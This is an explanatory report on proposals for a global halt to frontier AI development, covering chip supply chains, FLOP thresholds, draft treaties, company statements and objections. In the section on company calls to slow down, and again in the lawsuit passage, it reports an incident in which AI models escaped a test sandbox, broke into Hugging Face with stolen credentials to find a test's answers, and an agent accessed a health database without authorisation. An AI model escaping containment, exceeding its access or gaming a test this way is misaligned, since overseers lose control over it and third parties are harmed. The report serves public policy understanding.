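# A global halt to frontier AI development and controls on AI chips, including sales to the UAE and Saudi Arabia

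## Chips, training runs and the companies at the frontier

"Frontier AI" commonly refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and to the companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some researchers, campaigners and politicians want the United States and China to agree to a binding halt on AI development above a set limit. Such a halt would depend largely on controlling AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run the models. The United States already requires export licences for the most powerful of these chips and has allowed large sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, so debates about a halt often overlap with debates about chip exports.

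The people who want a halt mostly fear a loss of control. An automated process, rather than a programmer, sets the hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, that determine how a model behaves. Nobody can yet inspect the weights and say with certainty why a model made a given choice, or adjust them by hand to give it a particular goal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that AI much more capable than people, built this way, could permanently disempower humanity and would plausibly cause its extinction. Scher and colleagues also fear that there will be little time to react, because AI that can do AI research may improve itself within months or a few years. Even if people keep control of the AI, criminals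 or terrorists could use it for large cyberattacks or new biological weapons, and a state that expects a rival's AI to undermine its strategic deterrent has a reason to strike first. Experts disagree about how likely the worst outcome is. In a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, which Scher and colleagues cite, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad result, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task, while most put the chance lower.

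### Training, inference and FLOP

Building a frontier model requires chips, algorithms and people who know how to combine them. In training, the chips process enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust the model's weights a little at a time, until the model predicts the data well. Later rounds of training reward the model for giving useful answers and solving problems. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. Running a single copy takes far less hardware than training the model did, but a company with hundreds of millions of users also needs a great many chips for inference.

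Researchers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (10²⁴ is a one followed by 24 zeros). According to Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the inputs to AI, the largest run publicly known by mid-2026 was for xAI's model Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than a hundred times as much. Epoch AI also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

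Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that went on sale in 2022, peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If a large cluster achieves 40% of that peak, 100,000 H100s perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. By this rough calculation, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take them nearly five months.

FLOP measures the computation used to train a model and is only a loose guide to what the model can do. Some algorithmic advances make chips work more efficiently. Others, such as the "mixture of experts" design, use only part of the weights for each word. Careful choice of data also helps. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B comes close to Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer weights, thanks to the pruning and curation of its training data. A limit fixed in FLOP therefore permits more capable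 models every year, although benchmarks somewhat overstate what small models can do.

The number of people who can advance AI algorithms is harder to estimate. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online companion to the pro-halt book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates hundreds or low thousands, based on the staff of the top companies. It adds that a cautious estimate could be much higher, since the world has tens of millions of software engineers.

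### From lithography machine to data centre

Making advanced AI chips requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only one that makes them. Each machine is the size of a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The wafers come mainly from factories in Taiwan. TSMC, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, as Stanford HAI reports. A finished AI chip is more than a piece of printed silicon, however. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* follows three parts that the leading designers compete for:

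- logic wafers, from TSMC's most advanced production lines, which become the dies that do the arithmetic;
- high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that sit beside those dies and feed them data;
- advanced packaging, the step in which TSMC joins the dies and the memory into one unit.

A shortage of any one of them holds up the whole chip.

Nvidia designs the chips that supply over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and other companies manufacture them. Most of the rest comes from chips designed by Google (TPUs), Amazon (Trainium), AMD (Instinct) and China's Huawei (Ascend). Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* tracks all five designers.

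The chips then go into data centres. An H100 cost around $30,000 in mid-2025 and draws about as much power as an average American home. It is of little use outside a purpose-built hall because it needs industrial cooling. The chips use only about half of a site's electricity, and cooling, networking and other equipment use the rest. A data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and a capital cost of $35 billion. It was the largest known when Epoch AI published those figures, but a bigger one has since overtaken it. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Worldwide, AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compares to the consumption of New York state.

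### Why chips are easier to govern than ideas or people

Chips are physical objects that a government can count at the factory, stop at a border and inspect on site. The biggest clusters also need power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can detect. Algorithms and trained models are harder to control. People can email an algorithm, and its inventor can move to another company or country. A trained model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy.

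*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* bases its case for a halt on the AI chip supply chain. A few suppliers control whole steps of production, mostly in countries allied with the United States, so inspectors would have few factories to watch. AI chips are specialised enough that stopping their production would leave phones and home computers largely unaffected. The paper estimates that a country would probably need over a decade to replicate the supply chain. Its authors are advocates and describe their measures as first-draft ideas, but governments that oppose a halt rely on the same bottlenecks, since American export controls would achieve little if every country could make its own chips.

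China is the best available test of the claim that the supply chain is hard to copy. Export controls have cut Huawei off from the newest manufacturing equipment, so it still uses older production processes, and it is also short of memory. In 2026 it will produce roughly 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). The gap could widen by 2028, when Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Huawei's output would then be about 1% of Nvidia's, if it gets no foreign memory. These figures support the advocates' view for the rest of this decade but are weaker evidence about the 2030s. By then China may have solved some of these problems, and Huawei plans to stack its circuits vertically from 2030 to make up for its older processes.

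A more immediate weakness of controlling the factories is that it affects only future chips. By the end of 2025, companies had already bought chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, and these are spread among many owners. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a dangerous project would need. If that number fell from 100,000 to a few thousand, a government would have to look for projects in ordinary-sized buildings.

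### Who holds the computing power

Chip owners' holdings are usually compared in H100-equivalents, since a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates this figure by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit doesn't account for memory or the speed at which chips exchange data, both of which matter for inference. These omissions can make a large difference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* shows that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

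Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

Some of the best-known AI developers own very little of the computing power they use. OpenAI rents most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Even so, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents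 at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's best guess, which was less than a quarter of the total then running. Much of the rest is used to recommend posts and advertisements, power search features or serve other cloud customers. A limit on frontier training would therefore restrict a handful of developers, but anyone checking compliance would have to deal with the cloud companies whose chips those developers use.

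These totals go out of date quickly because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. Epoch AI found that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is a tenth of all the computing power the industry had sold by the end of 2025.

Computing power is distributed even more unevenly between countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself. All other countries together received less than a fifth. The estimate draws on customs records, which are unusually informative because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the data, adds that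 the American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China holds about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, so its chips are much weaker on average.

China lacks good chips more than it lacks buildings or electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the capacity of China's data centres of all kinds at over 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States. That is more than two-fifths of the American capacity, but China has about a seventh of the American AI computing power.

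Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows the same gap at a single site. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of the cooling units to estimate how much heat they could remove, and from that a power capacity of 286 megawatts for four buildings. Using estimates of Huawei's chip sales, they judged that the three buildings already in operation hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each worth 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 of the older 910B. The total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much capacity. Even at the top of the interval, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. After a broad search of Chinese sites, Cottier and Bye found only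 two others likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

National shares based on where chips are delivered understate the computing power Chinese companies can use, because some rent remote access to chips in other countries and some buy smuggled chips. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that these two sources probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

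## Who has called for a halt, and what each proposal asks

Proposals for a halt differ in what they would stop, for how long, and under what conditions work could resume. The strictest would end all large training runs worldwide, with no date for resuming them. Others would forbid only superintelligence, or only the construction of new data centres. Since July 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies and more than a thousand of their staff have joined the debate, but most of them want slower development, or the means to slow it, rather than a halt to training.

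### The proposals of 2023

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and write shared safety rules in the meantime. Over 30,000 people signed, but the laboratories ignored the request, according to EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy*. The letter, which Longterm Wiki reproduces in part, also set a longer-term standard that developers should build powerful systems only when they have good reason to expect positive effects and manageable risks, and should be more confident of this when the possible effects are larger.

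Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did not sign the letter because he thought a six-month pause was far too little. In an article for *TIME* the same month, he called for an indefinite, worldwide end to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted states to shut down the big computing clusters, track every AI chip sold and enforce the ban by airstrike if necessary.

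Later that year, Miotti (2023), working with Akash Wasil, set out a full draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. The treaty sets two limits on the compute used to develop AI systems. States would prohibit systems that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and information security. The treaty would also forbid human-level AI and superintelligence, however much compute they use. States would review the upper limit at least once a year to keep up with better algorithms. A future international agency could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that such systems could be built and deployed safely.

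Those limits now look very low. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the upper limit allows, and Grok 4 about 500 times as much. The draft also covers possession and use, so a state that adopted it unchanged today would have to withdraw the leading models from service and stop the training of new ones.

### What campaigners want now

PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, proposes a treaty that all members of the United Nations would sign and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The treaty would forbid the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless their safety can be guaranteed. A system counts as more powerful if it meets any one of three tests:

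- it has more than 10¹² parameters (the weights of the model);
- its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP;
- its developers or regulators expect it to be more capable than GPT-4.

DeepSeek-R1 shows why PauseAI needs a capability test as well as numerical limits. It has 671 billion parameters and was trained with less than half the permitted computation, so it falls below both limits, yet it is clearly more capable than the original GPT-4. But applying the capability test requires someone to predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

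PauseAI's proposed ban would still allow narrow systems, such as those that look for cancer in medical images. The group wants the ban to last until people know how to build more powerful systems safely and keep them under democratic control, or forever if that turns out to be impossible. It urges individual countries, especially the United States, to start at once, but it doesn't expect any of them to hold back for long while others carry on.

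In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would end only when scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time and public figures from the political left and right. The statement's brevity probably helped attract such a mixed group. It sets no FLOP limit, so people who disagree about today's training runs can all sign it. However, a government enforcing it would first have to decide which projects are on the way to superintelligence.

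In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called for a moratorium on building AI data centres, to give democracy time to catch up with the technology and to spread its benefits beyond the richest. This would slow the growth of American computing power, but companies could still train new models in existing data centres and build new ones abroad.

In late September 2026, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for a global moratorium on all frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. The most detailed current proposal is still the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, in which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs.

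### The companies' calls to slow down

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment during a cybersecurity test. They found a previously unknown software flaw that gave them internet access, then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

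Later that month more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), among them Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that the companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*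 (2026).

On 3 September, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California called on the companies to immediately negotiate a common limit on their pace and to let third parties verify that they keep to it (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*).

Amodei himself called for a slowdown about a week later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His two reasons are that AI has been speeding up the development of AI since roughly the summer and that the Hugging Face attack could have been far worse. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposes that each company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on their pace,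 and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He says pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

The heads of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day, Martin writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. He thinks they prefer pacing to a pause because many people in the industry believe that anything that can be invented eventually will be, which would make an indefinite pause impractical.

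At the end of November, Amodei (2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a law requiring companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait as an experiment.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown, projects that these waits would delay progress only modestly. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's median projections. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four,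 if the company kept to the rule throughout. The projections are very uncertain, but even the longest of these delays is well short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain for safety research.

On 6 December Amodei went further and said he would support a pause if China took part. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, describes the condition as a verifiable global freeze. Amodei called the chances of China joining "very low" but thought the attempt worth making, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026). He also doubted that such an agreement would last, and preferred a mix of national regulation, chip export controls and other measures, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026). This was a smaller change than the headlines suggested.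 Anthropic had said in June that a real pause would need companies in several countries, especially the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify, according to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026).

### A lawsuit and three bills

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop these companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

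The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the Hugging Face attack and lists later incidents, including an AI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, including the recursive self-improvement of AI systems and the development of superintelligence. A day after the filing, no court had ruled on the allegations and no defendant had responded. Even a complete victory would bind only the companies sued. Chinese developers could continue, so the result would be the one-sided halt that Amodei opposes.

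None of the main proposals in Congress would impose a general halt, but all would let the government block dangerous models. *Transformer*, a publication on AI policy, compared three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None had become law by 4 December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act's limit on capability growth comes closest to what supporters of a halt want, because a ban on release alone would let a company keep training a model and using it internally.

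| Proposal | What would stop | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | All large training runs, including military ones | No end date |
| Miotti, 2023 | Systems above 10²⁴ FLOP; human-level AI and superintelligence of any size | An international agency has compelling evidence of safety |
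| PauseAI, 2024 | General AI more powerful than GPT-4 | Safety and democratic control are assured |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus and strong public support |
| Sanders, December 2025 | Construction of AI data centres | Democracy has caught up with the technology |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet; the signatories want tools for a slowdown | No term |
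| Amodei, November 2026 | Use of a new model to improve its successors | 60 to 90 days for each model, at first |
| Nonprofits' lawsuit, November 2026 | New models from five American developers | As long as a court orders |
| Lifland, December 2026 | AI research and development, starting as soon as possible | A slowdown deal with China, or the failure of talks |
| Amodei, December 2026 | Frontier development worldwide, if China joins | No fixed term; he hopes for an extra year or two |

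### The argument for a halt

Supporters of a halt argue that developers don't know how to give a model the goals they intend, a task known as alignment. Today's models are weak enough for people to correct most failures, but an AI much more capable than its makers might resist correction, and people might not recover from its first serious failure. Automated AI research could produce such an AI soon. Because no company dares to stop alone, supporters conclude that governments must stop all of them together.

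The Hugging Face attack supports part of this argument by showing that a leading company could lose control of its models and not notice for days. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the models had no evident goal beyond passing a test. Amodei replies that the goal matters less than the behaviour, and that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage.

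Much of the disagreement between those who want to slow down and those who want to stop is about how long alignment will take. Amodei believes an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland and his colleagues think making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so they consider an international agreement necessary. They want the United States to pause its AI research first, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development, as slowly as it could without losing to China.

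Critics of a one-sided pause fear that careful developers would lose their lead to less careful ones. China's much smaller supply of advanced chips, described in the previous section, gives the United States some room for a short pause but little for a long one, during which China could catch up.

### Three objections

A halt would delay whatever good AI can do. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and he writes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Supporters of a halt answer that it would only postpone these benefits, while extinction would end them for good. Most would also leave existing models and specialised medical systems in use.

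That answer does not help the people who would die while they wait, but a rough calculation can weigh their deaths against the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year, or some 0.7% of everyone alive. Even if superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived, a year's delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. Anyone who thinks a year of safety research would cut that chance from 10% to 9% should therefore accept the delay. A halt of several decades is harder to justify, because as many people would die in each further year while the risk would probably fall by less.

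Other critics doubt the danger itself. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, and that societies can adapt to it with ordinary safeguards. Such critics have some support from the record of earlier warnings, since companies passed the limit in the 2023 letter long ago and no catastrophe followed. Amodei thinks a pause then made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of later ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

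The lack of a catastrophe so far is limited evidence against a halt, however, because the argument for one concerns systems more capable than any yet built. Recent incidents also make it harder to dismiss loss of control as speculation. Amodei now believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. With experts so divided, the case for preparing the means to stop is stronger than that for stopping at once, because preparation sacrifices far less if the fears turn out to be wrong.

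A halt could also concentrate power. Governments would need to know who owns large numbers of chips and what they do with them, and the companies that already have the best models might keep their lead while the ban lasted. Under PauseAI's proposal, an international agency would also have to approve new training runs above, for example, one billion parameters, a thousandth of the size at which the group's proposed ban begins. The group also suggests that governments consider restricting the publication of more efficient training algorithms and limiting advances in computer hardware, in case superintelligence one day becomes possible on consumer machines.

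Supporters reply that unrestricted development concentrates power too. A few American companies already own most of the world's AI computing power, and a superintelligence that obeyed its owner would give that owner far more power than any of them has today. Miotti's draft treaty tries to spread control through yearly conferences of all member states, and benefits through a duty to share the gains from safe AI. The supporters' reply is a good one as long as dangerous training needs large data centres, because inspectors would have few sites to watch and could leave most researchers alone. If better algorithms brought such training within reach of small groups, enforcing the same limit would require much closer surveillance of ordinary people, and the objection would be considerably stronger.

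## How a limit on training would work

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, sorts new training runs by the number of operations they use:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval before starting, and inspectors monitor the run.
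- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, states must prohibit training.

Existing models could stay in use, so companies could keep offering today's chatbots. Further training of an existing model, called post-training, would have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues think governments could not stop people from running downloaded copies but could stop large modifications, which take many chips.

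Before training a model in the middle range, a developer would submit the training code and an estimate of the FLOP, and give officials supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, and each would have to approve the run in writing. During training, officials could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if it showed worrying abilities. They could also make exceptions for safety tests, self-driving cars or medical technology, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

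Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict them before training. A numerical limit also leaves less room for dispute than a description of capabilities. As an example, they cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

### How long a run takes

At about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each (40% of peak speed), a thousand H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP after 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. The same calculation gives the times for other clusters:

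| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP (approval needed) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (banned) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

The row for 16 chips matters because the agreement would let people keep clusters of up to that size outside monitored sites. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster could reach the ban's training limit in two years rather than five, because they assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% of peak speed. Few people would train for that long on a single cluster, but 63 such clusters could reach the limit in a month if they could work together over the internet without losing speed. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that both frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods for distributed training. He suggests limiting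 the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers.

A developer with 100,000 chips could finish a forbidden training run in less than a day, so monthly inspections could easily miss it. The agreement therefore calls for continuous monitoring of large sites.

### Known models and the 2023 draft

Many existing models are well above the limit. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10²⁴ and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's 2024 model, took roughly 1.6 × 10²⁵. The first model known to pass 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3 in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

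The agreement would therefore limit new training to a smaller scale than developers were using in 2024. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and better algorithms will make a run of 10²⁴ FLOP more productive by the time any agreement takes effect. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits so low that the signatories had to scrap dozens of warships.

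Miotti's 2023 treaty draft has the same upper limit but begins regulation at 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of MIRI's figure. It gives little reason for either number except that computation is a stand-in for capability. A single H100 reaches 10²¹ FLOP in 29 days, so Miotti's lower limit could affect a student with one good chip. Scher and colleagues chose 10²² partly because a hobbyist would not pass it by accident and models of that size have so far seemed harmless. The 10²² threshold also fits their limit on unmonitored clusters, which can reach 10²² FLOP in weeks but 10²⁴ only in years.

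The two drafts also count operations differently. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers now train mostly with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and a company could argue over how to convert them. Scher and colleagues use the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the total number of operations in whatever format the developer used, so a developer can't get a larger allowance by switching to less precise numbers.

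The largest difference is that Scher and colleagues would leave existing models running, while Miotti's ban on possession and use would shut them down. Their version would take much less away from users and avoid a hunt for downloaded copies, but it is safe only as long as the existing models are safe.

### Two governments in charge

An Executive Council would govern the agreement by consensus. Its first and perhaps only members would be the United States and China. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body would review training runs, keep the list of approved methods and propose changes to the limits. The body's director-general could change a limit at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments accepted it.

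*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same FLOP limits but a council of 15. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold seats, other states would elect ten more, and most decisions would need only a majority. Scher and colleagues reduced the council to two governments because those two have the most power over AI and a small council can change the rules quickly.

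Other states would lose influence in exchange for that speed. They could recommend amendments, but the council could ignore them. The double veto would stop one government from loosening the limits under commercial pressure, but it would also let one government block tighter limits when better algorithms make them necessary.

### Better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

A fixed limit weakens as developers learn to reach the same capability with less computation, but estimates of how fast this happens vary widely. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the computation needed fell by a factor of about 3 each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, guesses about 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

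MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks only at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level on a capability index, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less computation than any earlier model. The computation needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and 60-fold on an average weighted by the author's judgement. At the other extreme, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of only 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay fixed.

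How long the limit would hold depends heavily on which estimate is used for how fast the computation needed to train a given model falls. Training Grok 4 took 500 times the permitted computation. If the computation needed to match it falls by a factor of *r* each year, a developer could do so within the limit log 500 / log *r* years after Grok 4's release in mid-2025.

| Yearly gain | Source of the estimate | Time until a permitted run could match Grok 4 |
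|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | 13 years |
| 3-fold | 2024 study used by Scher and colleagues | 5.7 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 2.7 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI, high estimate | 1.5 years |

The limit on unmonitored clusters would become less effective in the same way. If training efficiency tripled each year, governments would have to lower the limit from 16 H100s to about five after one year and two after two years to keep the same protection. After four years the limit would be a fifth of an H100, which is within the range of home computers.

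There are good reasons to doubt these projections' assumption that progress would continue at its old pace under a halt. Some improvements work much better at large scale. According to Epoch AI, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The paper estimates that two such scale-dependent changes account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the move to transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If growing training runs produced much of the measured progress, stopping that growth would slow progress.

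However, this finding is extrapolated from experiments of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to training runs 100,000 times as large. The agreement would also still allow runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, which are large enough to benefit from everything developers have learned so far.

Better data is another source of gains, and developers could get around the limit by using existing models to produce it. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training computation. The agreement leaves the largest models in service, so developers could use them to train smaller ones throughout the halt. Officials could keep distillation off the list of approved methods, but the list does not apply below 10²² FLOP. Distillation is mainly a way to catch up, so this weakness would spread today's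 abilities more than it would create new ones.

### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues have two replies to the problem of better algorithms. One is for officials to test models from the middle range, see how much capability a given amount of computation now produces, and lower the limits if necessary. That works for a while, but each reduction brings more people under supervision, and nobody has a good plan for supervising home computers.

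Their other reply is to slow the algorithms themselves. The agreement would restrict research on:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop;
- distributed training, and other ways of avoiding the limits;
- the manufacture of AI chips;
- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips.

Officials would classify each line of research as controlled or banned. Researchers could pursue controlled work under supervision, but nobody could fund, teach or publish banned work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain unrestricted.

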